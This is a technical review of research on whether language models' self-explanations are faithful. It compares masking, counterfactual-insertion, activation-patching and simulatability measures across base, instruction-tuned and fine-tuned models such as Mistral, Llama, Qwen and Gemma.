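| Mistral-7B, untuned | 19.27 | 30.28 | 5.50 | 44.04 | 100.00 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 8.85 | 15.93 | 2.65 | 14.16 | 84.96 |
| Llama-2-7B, untuned | 20.56 | 37.38 | 15.89 | 50.47 | 71.03 |
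| Llama-2-7B, tuned | 14.16 | 16.81 | 5.31 | 20.35 | 72.57 |
| Llama-3-8B, untuned | 36.94 | 27.03 | 4.50 | 40.54 | 67.57 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | 16.07 | 15.18 | 0.89 | 22.32 | 73.21 |

Mistral was 90.27% accurate before fine-tuning, so label collapse doesn't explain why saliency's margin over random words fell from 24.78 to 13.28 points. The percentages correspond to about 33 flips in 109 biographies before tuning and 18 in 113 after, so the standard error of that fall is roughly 6 points. Mistral's fall alone could be partly chance, but the margin also fell by about 10 points for Llama-2 and 8 for Llama-3.

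Either the explanations got worse or the models' predictions became harder to change by masking. Fayyaz and colleagues favour the second explanation. They suggest that further training teaches a model more cues, so it can rely on the ones left unmasked.

Suppose a biography contains "surgical", "MRCS" (a surgeon's qualification) and "SpR" (a grade of specialist trainee), and the model answers "surgeon" when its score is above zero. Before fine-tuning, the score starts at −1, "surgical" adds 2 and the other two words add nothing. Masking "surgical" therefore lowers the score from 1 to −1 and flips the answer. After fine-tuning, each of the three words adds 2, so the score is 5. An explanation that names "surgical" and "MRCS" as important is correct, but masking both words doesn't flip the answer because "SpR" alone keeps the score at 1.

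The best evidence again comes from the human rationale. Its flip rate for Mistral fell from 44.04% to 14.16% after fine-tuning, although the words were the same, so worse explanations can't account for the drop. Masking everything still flipped 84.96% of the predictions, so the tuned model still relied on the biographies. Saliency went from 14 points behind the human rationale to slightly ahead of it, and its F1 score rose. These results favour redundancy over a decline in the explanations, at least for Mistral.

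Part of the drop may come from how replies were counted. Untuned Mistral's 100% in the last column is odd, because if it had given each blank biography one of the five occupations, at least a few of those answers should have matched its earlier ones. It more likely gave some other reply, such as that it couldn't tell. Fine-tuning teaches a model always to name an occupation, so if such replies counted as flips, the tuned model would flip less often for that reason alone.

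### Comparing scores across models

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that redundancy distorts the graded masking tests too. Their version of comprehensiveness removes the words one after another, from the highest score to the lowest, and averages the drop in the model's output over all the steps. They apply it to two simple models with four inputs, all equal to 1:

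f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

In a linear model the exact attributions are the coefficients, so both explanations are perfect. The drops average 0.75 for f₁ (0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0) and 0.90 for f₂ (0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0). The second model scores better only because it relies heavily on one input.

Real redundancy is more extreme, because removing one of two inputs has no effect if either is enough to produce the output. Edin and colleagues describe a model made of such pairs. In an exhaustive search, no removal order scores above 0.6. When both inputs in each pair are necessary, the best order scores 0.925.

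The limits also vary in language models. On the same short Yelp reviews, the highest score that any order could reach averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier. A score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

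Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the words, so for longer texts the search keeps only the most promising orders. The rescaling often changed which model looked more faithful but mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within one model.

They suspect, but didn't test, that flip rates have the same flaw. If they're right, Fayyaz and colleagues' finding that attributions beat prompted lists in a tuned model is more reliable than any comparison of flip rates before and after tuning. To improve that comparison, one could search each biography for any set of k words that flips the prediction, and score an explanation only on the biographies where such a set exists.

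### When the model reasons in full sentences

Word lists are a narrow kind of self-explanation. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) studied the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions, school mathematics and questions about everyday situations. The training data contained only answers, except in mathematics.

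The first test of faithfulness cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and then prompted the model for an answer. If the answer is the same as with the full reasoning, the missing steps probably didn't matter. The second test replaced the later steps with dots. The third paraphrased them, which shouldn't change the answer if the model follows the argument rather than the wording.

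After tuning on the medical or everyday questions, Llama-3's answers generally stayed the same more often when its reasoning was cut short or replaced with dots, so the reasoning had less influence on them. The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 barely changed. Cutting GPT-4's reasoning short had little effect on its answers even before tuning, so the reasoning's influence had less room to decline.

As with the biographies, the result may have a partly harmless explanation, since a model that has learned to answer directly no longer needs its own reasoning steps. But paraphrasing the reasoning changed Llama-3's answers more often on average after fine-tuning, which wouldn't happen if the tuned model simply ignored its reasoning. The tuned Llama-3 also often wrote poor reasoning, which may have made its answers easier to change.

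### Newer models and reasons that researchers planted

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat Fayyaz and colleagues' comparison on stronger models. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) uses the most similar materials, with prompted word attributions on e-SNLI from models of up to 72 billion parameters. It tests the effect of storing the weights at lower precision, which reduced faithfulness on average, but not the effect of training the model on the task.

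Other recent work avoids masks by training models to choose for reasons the researchers set in advance. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose for 100 invented customers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each customer had five random weights between −100 and 100 for attributes such as ceiling height, and preferred the option with the higher weighted sum. The training data included 50 choices per customer but not the weights.

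The researchers then estimated the weights behind each model's new choices and asked the model, in a separate conversation, how heavily it weighed each attribute. The fine-tuned models had learned their weights from training on choices alone, and the weights they reported correlated with the estimates at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the untuned models correlated with the same estimates at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the match.

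It's less clear that fine-tuning on the task made the models better at reporting. For customers who never appeared in the training data, the tuned models used their existing preferences, and their reports of these preferences correlated with their choices at 0.46 and 0.40, only a little lower than for the customers they were trained on. Training on correct reports produced larger gains, and *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise trains on explanations instead of predictions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that a model could be retrieving a stored fact about its preferences without observing how it decides, a possibility that Plunkett and colleagues also leave open.

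Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the intended weights and those behind their choices. Only the 32-billion-parameter model learned to describe its choices accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their behaviour.

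Even in the largest model, the reports became accurate later than the choices did. In a longer look at its training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights by checkpoint 1,000, but its reports correlated with those choices at only 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Stopping training when the task score levelled off would have produced a competent model with unreliable explanations. A Gemma-4 model with 31 billion parameters gave faithful reports without this delay, while a smaller Gemma-4 model never gave faithful reports.

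Atkinson and colleagues propose that a model can describe a learned preference only if it is stored early enough in the network for the layers that put things into words to use it. When they removed the trained additions layer by layer, the removal affected the later checkpoint five or six layers earlier in the network than it affected the first one.

They tested this on the 14-billion-weight model, which couldn't describe its preferences after ordinary tuning. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made its reports much more accurate, and it still made good choices. So even with the same labels, the choice of which layers to train can affect how well a model explains itself. Fayyaz and colleagues' models had 7 or 8 billion weights. At that size, Qwen3 also learned the task without learning to describe it, though reporting numerical preferences is a different skill from listing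 the words that decide a label.

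## Can general instruction tuning replace task-specific fine-tuning?

An instruction-tuned model explains its answers when asked, without task-specific fine-tuning. It is less clear whether its explanations are more faithful than those a base model writes by imitating examples. In the largest comparison, the result depended on the dataset, while two smaller comparisons mostly favoured instruction-tuned models.

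Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, ran the largest comparison. They tested 34 base models, the instruction-tuned version of each, and seven proprietary chat models. The open models range from 0.5 billion weights to more than 70 billion, and the newest are from early 2025. The three tasks were e-SNLI; ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five options; and ComVE, where the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense. They did not train any of the models further on these tasks for the experiment.

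### Adding a word instead of taking one away

A free-text explanation gives no list of words to mask, so Siegel and colleagues add a word to the input and check whether the explanation mentions it. After the model answers the original question, the researchers insert a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb and run the model again from scratch. If the label changes, the inserted word affected the answer. A separate model keeps only the most natural 5% of insertions, which leaves 20,000 per dataset.

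In one example from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the premise is that a teacher warns her students about their behaviour in a museum, and the hypothesis is that she wants her class to enjoy a field trip. The model predicted neutral with certainty. Adding "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed its prediction to contradiction, with a probability of 97.2%. Its explanation mentioned the added word, stating that telling students to be quiet contradicts the idea of exultant enjoyment.

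In the second, an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. The model predicted neutral (99.8%), and its explanation was that he could be sweeping inside a building. When the building was described as "greyish", the model predicted entailment (93.8%). The new explanation was that sweeping the ground implies he is outdoors, and it didn't mention "greyish".

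Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2023 as the counterfactual test. Written as a score for faithfulness, it is

CT = (insertions that changed the label and appear in the explanation) / (insertions that changed the label)

The two examples together would score 1/2. The test checks whether an explanation describes the decision, which *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) calls explanatory faithfulness. Lobo and colleagues instead tested causal faithfulness, which is whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, by cutting that reasoning short.

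A model can get a perfect score on the counterfactual test by copying the whole input into every explanation. The test score is the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of label-changing insertions that the explanations mention. To detect copying, one also has to measure the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the same share for insertions that don't change the label, because copying the input makes both rates 100%.

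### When words that matter are rare

The phi-CCT (phi-correlational counterfactual test) combines the two rates into one number, the correlation between whether an insertion changed the label and whether the explanation mentions it. An older version correlates mentions with how far the label probabilities moved, but many proprietary models don't provide those probabilities. Across all the experimental settings, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the older measure, while the plain counterfactual test accounted for only 9%.

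If k is the number of label-changing insertions divided by the number of harmless ones, then

φ = √k·(TPR − FPR) / √[(k·TPR + FPR)·(k·(1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR)]

The score therefore depends on k, which has more to do with the researchers' choice of words to insert than with the explanations. Take an invented model that writes long explanations when asked for detail and short ones when asked to be concise:

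| Explanations | TPR | FPR | φ when both kinds of insertion are equally common | φ when 1 insertion matters for every 100 that don't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Short | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The long explanations score higher in the balanced case and lower in the unbalanced one. The unbalanced case has 100 harmless insertions for each one that matters, so a false positive rate of 0.20 produces 40 irrelevant mentions for every relevant one, which lowers the correlation.

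The real data are nearly this unbalanced. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the label that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct predicted. The model's explanations also scored as more faithful on the phi-CCT when it was prompted for concise explanations than for comprehensive ones.

Siegel and colleagues propose F-AUROC (faithfulness as the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve) to avoid the problem. They ask a model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot each setting with its FPR on the horizontal axis and its TPR on the vertical axis. They add the points (0, 0) for mentioning nothing and (1, 1) for mentioning everything, draw the outer boundary around all the points, and measure the area under it. An area of 0.5 means that mentions carry no information about what mattered, and 1 is perfect. The long explanations in the table give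 0.65 on their own and 0.66 with the short ones added, whatever the value of k.

F-AUROC can't reliably compare instruction-tuned models with base models, because base models don't consistently follow requests for a certain length. Siegel and colleagues computed it only for instruction-tuned models. Even with a rough version for base models, the comparison would be unfair, since each additional length setting can increase the area but never reduce it.

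### Base models copy the length of their examples

Every prompt contained ten training examples. For base models, these included human-written explanations, because base models don't produce coherent explanations without examples to imitate. Instruction-tuned models received prompts both with and without these explanations. The prompts without explanations still showed ten questions with correct labels, so this wasn't a zero-shot test.

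As measured by the phi-CCT, the instruction-tuned models were more faithful than the base models on ECQA but less faithful on e-SNLI. The base models mentioned both kinds of insertions less often than the instruction-tuned models on e-SNLI and ComVE, and more often on ECQA.

The reason is probably the length of the human explanations. A typical one from e-SNLI is "A yellow shirt cannot be red." In ECQA, people also explain why the other options are wrong. For a question about an empty bucket, one explanation is that a well can run dry, while a garden shed, a utility closet and a laundry don't store water. The base models' explanations were about as long as these examples. Without human explanations, the instruction-tuned models wrote more than people do on e-SNLI and ComVE and less on ECQA. With them, their lengths and rates moved towards those of the base models.

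Siegel and colleagues also plotted true positive rate against false positive rate for Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. Larger models did better on both rates. At a given size, the base and instruction-tuned models often fell at different points along the same curve. Instruction tuning therefore lets a user choose how much an explanation mentions, but doesn't clearly make the model better at including what mattered and omitting what didn't.

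A modest improvement could still have gone unnoticed. If 1.4% of 20,000 insertions change the label, the TPR is calculated from about 280 cases, and its 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. The base models also had the advantage of ten explanations that someone had written for the prompt. An instruction-tuned model produced similarly faithful explanations without them, which saves work on a new task.

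### Why larger and more accurate models score higher

Size and accuracy had a much clearer effect than instruction tuning. Within each family of instruction-tuned models, larger models had a higher F-AUROC, and every measure rose with task accuracy.

A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten instruction-tuned LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models to change their own predictions by editing the input as little as possible. Model size was the strongest determinant of the edits' quality, and larger models were much more likely to find an edit that changed the prediction. This trend may not continue indefinitely, since Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found no clear link between size and simulatability among proprietary models.

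Siegel and colleagues offer an account of the trend that should limit how much people read into it. If there is one natural way to solve a problem, a competent model will probably use it, and a model trained to write explanations that people find plausible will describe it. The explanation is then faithful, but not because the model reported on its own processing.

An e-SNLI pair about a few boys throwing a football illustrates this. When the hypothesis changed from "Boys playing" to "Boys melodramatically playing", Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's label changed from entailment to neutral. Its explanation was that the text doesn't describe how the boys are playing. Anyone who knew the label would give that reason, so correctly mentioning "melodramatically" is weak evidence of self-knowledge. "Greyish" is a better test because it changed the label and no person would think to cite it.

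The scores combine inserted words that people would expect to matter with ones they wouldn't. A more informative test would ask people which insertions should matter, then report the TPR separately for each group. If the TPR's rise with accuracy came only from the expected words, larger models would be better at the task and at sounding sensible, but no better at disclosing unexpected influences. Siegel and colleagues suggest a related experiment, using tasks with several plausible routes to an answer and insertions that affect only some of those routes.

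The check for mentions is also crude, because it searches for the inserted word or another form of it. An explanation that uses a synonym counts as an omission, and one that names a building's colour only to call it irrelevant would count as a mention.

### Comparing the answer and the explanation inside the model

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, reached a more favourable conclusion about instruction tuning using a different measure. They tested whether a model's explanation depends on the same internal states as its answer, using activation patching, which copies a state from one run of a model into another.

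For the soccer pair, the procedure would go as follows:

1. Run the model on the original pair and record the probability of its answer, contradiction. Suppose this is 0.9.
2. Replace "Five" with "Ten" in the premise, which makes the correct label entailment, and run the model again. Suppose the probability of contradiction falls to 0.1.
3. Repeat the second run, but at one word position and one layer, replace the model's internal vector with the one from the first run. If the probability of contradiction rises to 0.7, that vector has an effect of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.
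4. Do this for every layer and every position from the changed word onwards, which gives a table of effects Cₐ for the answer.
5. Repeat the process with the words of the model's explanation as the output, and average over those words to get a second table, Cₑ.

The score, called Causal Faithfulness or CaF, is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

CaF = Cₐ·Cₑ / (‖Cₐ‖ ‖Cₑ‖)

CaF runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the overall size of the effects. If three vectors have effects of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 on the answer and 0.03, 0.01 and 0 on the explanation, CaF is 1. If the effects on the explanation are 0.01, 0.03 and 0 instead, CaF is 0.6.

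Yeo and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models of three sizes on e-SNLI, ComVE and CoS-E, another set of common-sense questions. These are the scores for each base model and its instruction-tuned version:

| Model | CoS-E | e-SNLI | ComVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.13 → 0.25 | 0.08 → 0.11 | −0.06 → 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 → 0.39 | 0.26 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.34 → 0.37 | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.39 → 0.51 |

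The instruction-tuned version scored higher in all nine comparisons, although some of the differences are small for 100 inputs per task.

CaF doesn't account for the content of an explanation. If a model wrote that the number of children is irrelevant, the words of that explanation could still depend heavily on "five" and "ten", so the score could be high even though the explanation is false. A high score is evidence that an answer and an explanation draw on the same information, which is probably necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

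Yeo and colleagues defend patching by showing that it gives the changed words more weight than the other words in nearly 95% of ComVE cases, while Shapley values often fail to. This advantage is partly built into the method, because the changed words are the only difference between the two runs, so copying their vectors back at an early layer almost restores the original input. A stronger argument for patching is that swapping one word for another leaves a normal sentence, while masking creates unnatural inputs.

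### Metric, models or prompts?

The choice of metric matters. Yeo and colleagues also computed CC-SHAP, which compares the input words' Shapley values for the answer with those for the explanation. On the same models and tasks, CC-SHAP rose with instruction tuning in only five of the nine comparisons, and it fell for the 27B model on all three tasks.

Their version of the counterfactual test did favour the instruction-tuned model every time, but it counts an input as faithful whenever the insertions fail to change the label. A model will therefore look more faithful merely because its labels are harder to change. If insertions change the label for 40 of 100 inputs and the explanations mention the inserted word in 10 of those, Siegel and colleagues' formula gives 25%, but this version gives 70%. For the instruction-tuned models, between 10% and 70% of inputs passed without a label change.

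The two studies' results are closer when CaF, which normally compares layers as well as words, compares only words. When Yeo and colleagues combined the layers to do this, instruction tuning slightly lowered the e-SNLI score for two of the three model sizes (from 0.14 to 0.12 for 2B and from 0.42 to 0.40 for 27B). Siegel and colleagues' test also concerns only words, and e-SNLI is the dataset where their base models did better. On CoS-E and ComVE, however, instruction tuning still raised the word-only CaF scores at every size.

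The difference in models explains less. Yeo and colleagues used only one family, Gemma 2, and Siegel and colleagues included the same three Gemma 2 pairs among their 34. The phi-CCT for those pairs alone would show whether Gemma 2 is unusual.

Accuracy may account for part of the gain in CaF, since instruction tuning raised it in eight of the nine comparisons. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because an instruction-tuned model can be compared with a larger base model of about the same accuracy:

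| Task | Instruction-tuned model | Accuracy | CaF | Base model | Accuracy | CaF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoS-E | 2B | 58% | 0.25 | 9B | 58% | 0.18 |
| ComVE | 2B | 69% | 0.44 | 9B | 68% | 0.24 |
| e-SNLI | 9B | 90% | 0.41 | 27B | 91% | 0.34 |

The prompts are harder to rule out. Yeo and colleagues gave their base models three worked examples and their instruction-tuned models none. The examples, rather than the input, may have determined many of the base models' words, which would make Cₑ less like Cₐ. Yeo and colleagues also sampled words at random from the models' probabilities, whereas Siegel and colleagues always took the most likely word. Base models usually spread probability over more words than instruction-tuned models do, so sampling may have made their explanations more erratic.

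Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, removed the difference in examples by giving none to either kind of model. They tested five base models and their chat versions, and these are the CC-SHAP scores on e-SNLI for explanations written after the answer:

| Model | Base | Chat version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 7B | −0.11 | 0.13 |
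| LLaMA 2 13B | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral scored higher on most of the other tasks too, but Falcon showed no clear pattern. For LLaMA 2 7B, the score rose even though accuracy on e-SNLI fell from 23% to 21%, both below the one-in-three rate of guessing. Unequal prompts can't have caused these gains. But a base model given no examples may hardly produce an explanation, so the comparison partly measures whether the model can follow the request. Siegel and colleagues, whose design is the fairest of the three to base models, are also the only ones who found no general advantage for instruction tuning.

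Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all such tests, including their own, measure self-consistency (whether a model's answers and explanations fit together) rather than faithfulness. A model could produce consistent answers and explanations through separate internal processes. They also found no trend with model size, but they could easily have missed one because they tested only a few sizes, with 100 inputs per task.

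Researchers can choose between metrics by testing them on explanations whose faithfulness is already known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this by editing models so that one of two explanations is faithful and the other isn't, then counting how often a metric scores the faithful one higher. If a metric does well on these edited models, its results on instruction tuning would be more credible.

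### The comparison that nobody has run

These studies compare base models with instruction-tuned ones, but none includes a model fine-tuned on the task. Fayyaz and colleagues tested fine-tuned models, but no base models or free-text explanations. Any conclusion about whether instruction tuning can replace task-specific fine-tuning is therefore an inference from experiments that used different models and measures.

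A direct test would compare four versions of one model: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and each of these fine-tuned on the same e-SNLI labels. All four could receive the same ten examples, with human explanations of a fixed length, and researchers could report TPR and FPR separately. The test should also compare versions at similar accuracy, because fine-tuning on labels could raise the scores just by making the model better at the task.

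Neither kind of training directly rewards explanations that identify what changed the answer. Cheah, Siegel and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turn tests like these into a training objective that does. When they trained only on random word insertions, some of the effect carried over to phrases that reveal a user's bias in Llama 3.1 8B but not in Qwen3-8B, and they can't yet explain the difference.

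## When are zero-shot explanations informative?

An instruction-tuned model can give useful explanations of its answers without fine-tuning on the task, but their quality depends as much on the task as on the model. The words it lists as important to its answer match human rationales best when a few distinctive words determine the answer. Its written explanations usually help an observer predict its other answers, although another model's explanation would provide most of the same benefit.

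### Where models pick the same words as people

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked instruction-tuned models to list the words behind their answers. The current version of the study covers Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, with no worked examples in the prompt. There were three tasks:

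- Sentiment: single sentences from film reviews, about 20 tokens long, in English, Danish and Italian.
- Forced labour: news articles averaging 945 tokens. The model decides whether an article contains evidence of a particular warning sign, such as excessive overtime.
- Climate claims: a claim with five statements from Wikipedia, about 200 tokens in all. The model decides whether each statement supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

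They measured agreement with human rationales by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of words that the person and the model both select or both leave out, and p_e is the share expected by chance. For example, if a person and a model each select four words from a 20-word text and have two in common, they agree on 16 words, so p_o is 0.80. p_e is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so κ is 0.375, while F1 is 0.50.

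The ranges below cover the four models. The classification score is the F1 for each label, averaged over labels.

| Task | Classification score | Agreement with people (κ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, English | 0.98 to 1.00 | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.65 to 0.76 | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 0.37 to 0.60 | 0.19 to 0.27 |
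| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.25 to 0.57 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Climate statements | 0.40 to 0.54 | 0.12 to 0.24 |

Text length alone can't explain the differences in agreement. The climate texts are about a fifth as long as the news articles and have simpler sentences, yet agreement on them was mostly lower than for overtime or violence.

The four warning signs are a better comparison because the articles all come from one collection. The selected words for overtime included "hours" and "day", and those for violence included "sexual" and "violence". For the other two signs, they were words like "workers" and "labour", which occur throughout the collection. Agreement was generally higher for the signs whose evidence had distinctive words, although the ranges overlap slightly.

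Climate claims are also hard for people. The average κ between the three annotators was 0.36, so Gemma's 0.24 is closer to human performance than it looks. One claim, "The polar bear population has been growing", names neither a place nor a period, so it is unclear which statements are relevant to it. Annotators also had to decide whether words supported or contradicted the claim, which added another way to disagree.

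### Other languages and missing mistakes

The models classified sentiment nearly as well in Danish and Italian as in English, with scores from 0.84 to 1.00. Mistral scored 0.96 in Danish and 0.97 in Italian, but its word lists' agreement with people was only 0.32 and 0.31. Gemma's agreement in Danish was 0.33. A model can therefore stay accurate in another language while its word lists become less plausible. Different people annotated each language, though, so some of the gap may come from the human rationales.

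The English result may make zero-shot explanations look better than they are. Brandl and Eberle assume that the English reviews were in most of the models' training data, since the dataset is old and popular. The forced-labour articles are less likely to have been in the training data, so the results on them may better indicate how zero-shot explanations would perform on a new task.

Gemma had the highest overall agreement with people but the lowest average classification score on forced labour. The researchers requested rationales on that task only after correct answers, which helps explain the difference. Mistakes therefore couldn't lower a model's agreement score, and each model explained a different set of articles.

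Gemma's classification score for abuse of vulnerability was 0.25. A model that always answered "no" would score between 0.43 and 0.47 if the researchers used all 989 articles, so Gemma probably answered "yes" far too often. If so, it would have listed words for nearly every article with that warning sign, including the difficult ones, so its agreement wouldn't come from explaining only easy cases.

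### Why two studies disagree about attributions

Brandl and Eberle also masked words, leaving out the climate claims, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. For the first 5–10% of words masked, the models' own lists did at least as well as human rationales and better than layer-wise relevance propagation or Input×Gradient. By contrast, Fayyaz and colleagues had found that attributions generally did better than prompted lists.

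The order of masking may explain much of this. A list from a person or a model has no ranking, so Brandl and Eberle searched for one by repeatedly masking whichever listed words lowered the probability most. For the attributions, they masked words in order of attribution score. When they masked a model's list in random order instead, the probability fell less sharply. The search therefore gave the lists an advantage over the attributions.

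The search may also explain why, in the long articles, the probability fell at first and then recovered. Brandl and Eberle suggest that removing one phrase changes the meaning of the remaining evidence. But a search that starts with the words whose masking lowers the probability most will leave until later the words that have little effect or count against the answer. Masking words that count against the answer raises the probability, so some recovery is likely even if the phrases don't interact.

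Attributions could also fall on any word in the prompt, and the highest scores often went to the marker that opens the model's input. In news articles, high scores also went to "Reuters", "CNN", dates and bylines. These scores may be faithful, because the model needs the opening marker to process the text, but a reader learns little about forced labour from them. Fayyaz and colleagues' gradient attributions often matched human rationales well above chance, so they must have fallen mostly on the words of the task.

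Several other differences seem less important:

- Attribution method: both studies used Input×Gradient. Relevance propagation was more faithful than Input×Gradient in Brandl and Eberle's tests, so a weak choice of method doesn't explain why attributions lost.
- Prompt: Fayyaz and colleagues stated a label and asked for the important words, while Brandl and Eberle asked after the model's own correct answer. A list could be more faithful when it follows the model's own answer, but neither study compared the two formats.
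- Wrong answers: Fayyaz and colleagues kept them, and some of their untuned models gave nearly every input the same label. That can't explain everything, because saliency also beat the lists for two of the three untuned models on biographies, which they classified well.
- Models: both studies included a Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, so the newer models in one of them are unlikely to be the main reason.

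A fair rematch would limit the attributions to the words of the text and order both kinds of explanation by the same rule.

### Earlier checks on a model's own edits

Madsen and colleagues had already shown this dependence on the task in 2024, when they tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral chat models. In their self-consistency checks, they asked a model for an explanation that made a prediction about its behaviour, then tested that prediction in a new conversation.

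For example, Llama 2 70B rejected a résumé for a senior software job. When asked to change at most five words so that it would accept the candidate, it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. It accepted the edited résumé in a new conversation, so the explanation passed. In the same conversation, the model could have accepted it just because the earlier request had asked for that outcome.

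The models also had to list the important words or redact them. These explanations passed if the model could no longer classify the text without those words. On film reviews, the most faithful explanations were edits for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's edits passed consistently only on film reviews. Its word lists did well only on an inference dataset and on bAbI-1, a set of artificial stories in which just two words matter, a person and a place.

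The bAbI-1 result fits the pattern in the forced-labour articles, since a short list can contain everything relevant. Film reviews often express the same opinion several times, so a correct but incomplete list may leave enough evidence for the model to classify the review. This explanation is an inference, and Mistral's success on the same reviews shows that the problem can be avoided.

Changing the wording of the prompts made little difference for Llama 2 70B. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people can't generally trust self-explanations. Passing a check doesn't prove self-knowledge either, since information about what employers want is enough to write a successful edit. Madsen and colleagues also discarded wrong answers, because if a model had misclassified a positive review as negative, a request to make it negative would succeed with no edit.

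### Predicting what the model will do next

Mayne and colleagues provide the strongest evidence in favour of zero-shot explanations. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families without tuning any of them on the tasks. Six of the seven datasets are tables of records about, for example, patients who may have heart disease or employees who may leave their jobs. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

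For the records, the test goes as follows:

1. The model answers a yes-or-no question about one record and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another record that differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. An observer sees both records and the model's first answer, and predicts its answer for the new record.
4. The observer predicts again after reading the explanation.

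Changing records in this way avoids unnatural inputs. The measure, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), divides the improvement by the largest one possible:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. For Qwen 3 32B, accuracy rose from 71.18% to 81.44%, so NSG is 10.26/28.82, or about 36%. An NSG of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative NSG means observers did better without them.

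The observers were five language models, and these are average results:

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3% | 76.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
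| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Across all 18 models, the gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. Model size mattered mainly for weak models. Gemma 3 peaked by 4 billion parameters, although Qwen 3 kept improving up to 32 billion. The proprietary models showed no clear trend, and giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2 more time to reason changed little.

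The smallest Qwen model chose the same class for almost every record. An explanation that cites a patient's cholesterol suggests that a different level might change the answer, but this model's answer would almost never change. That may be why its explanations added so little once observers had seen one of its answers.

### How much of the gain is about this model?

An explanation could help simply by reminding the observer which features usually matter. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one for the same answer from a model in a different family. They used the three strongest models in each family.

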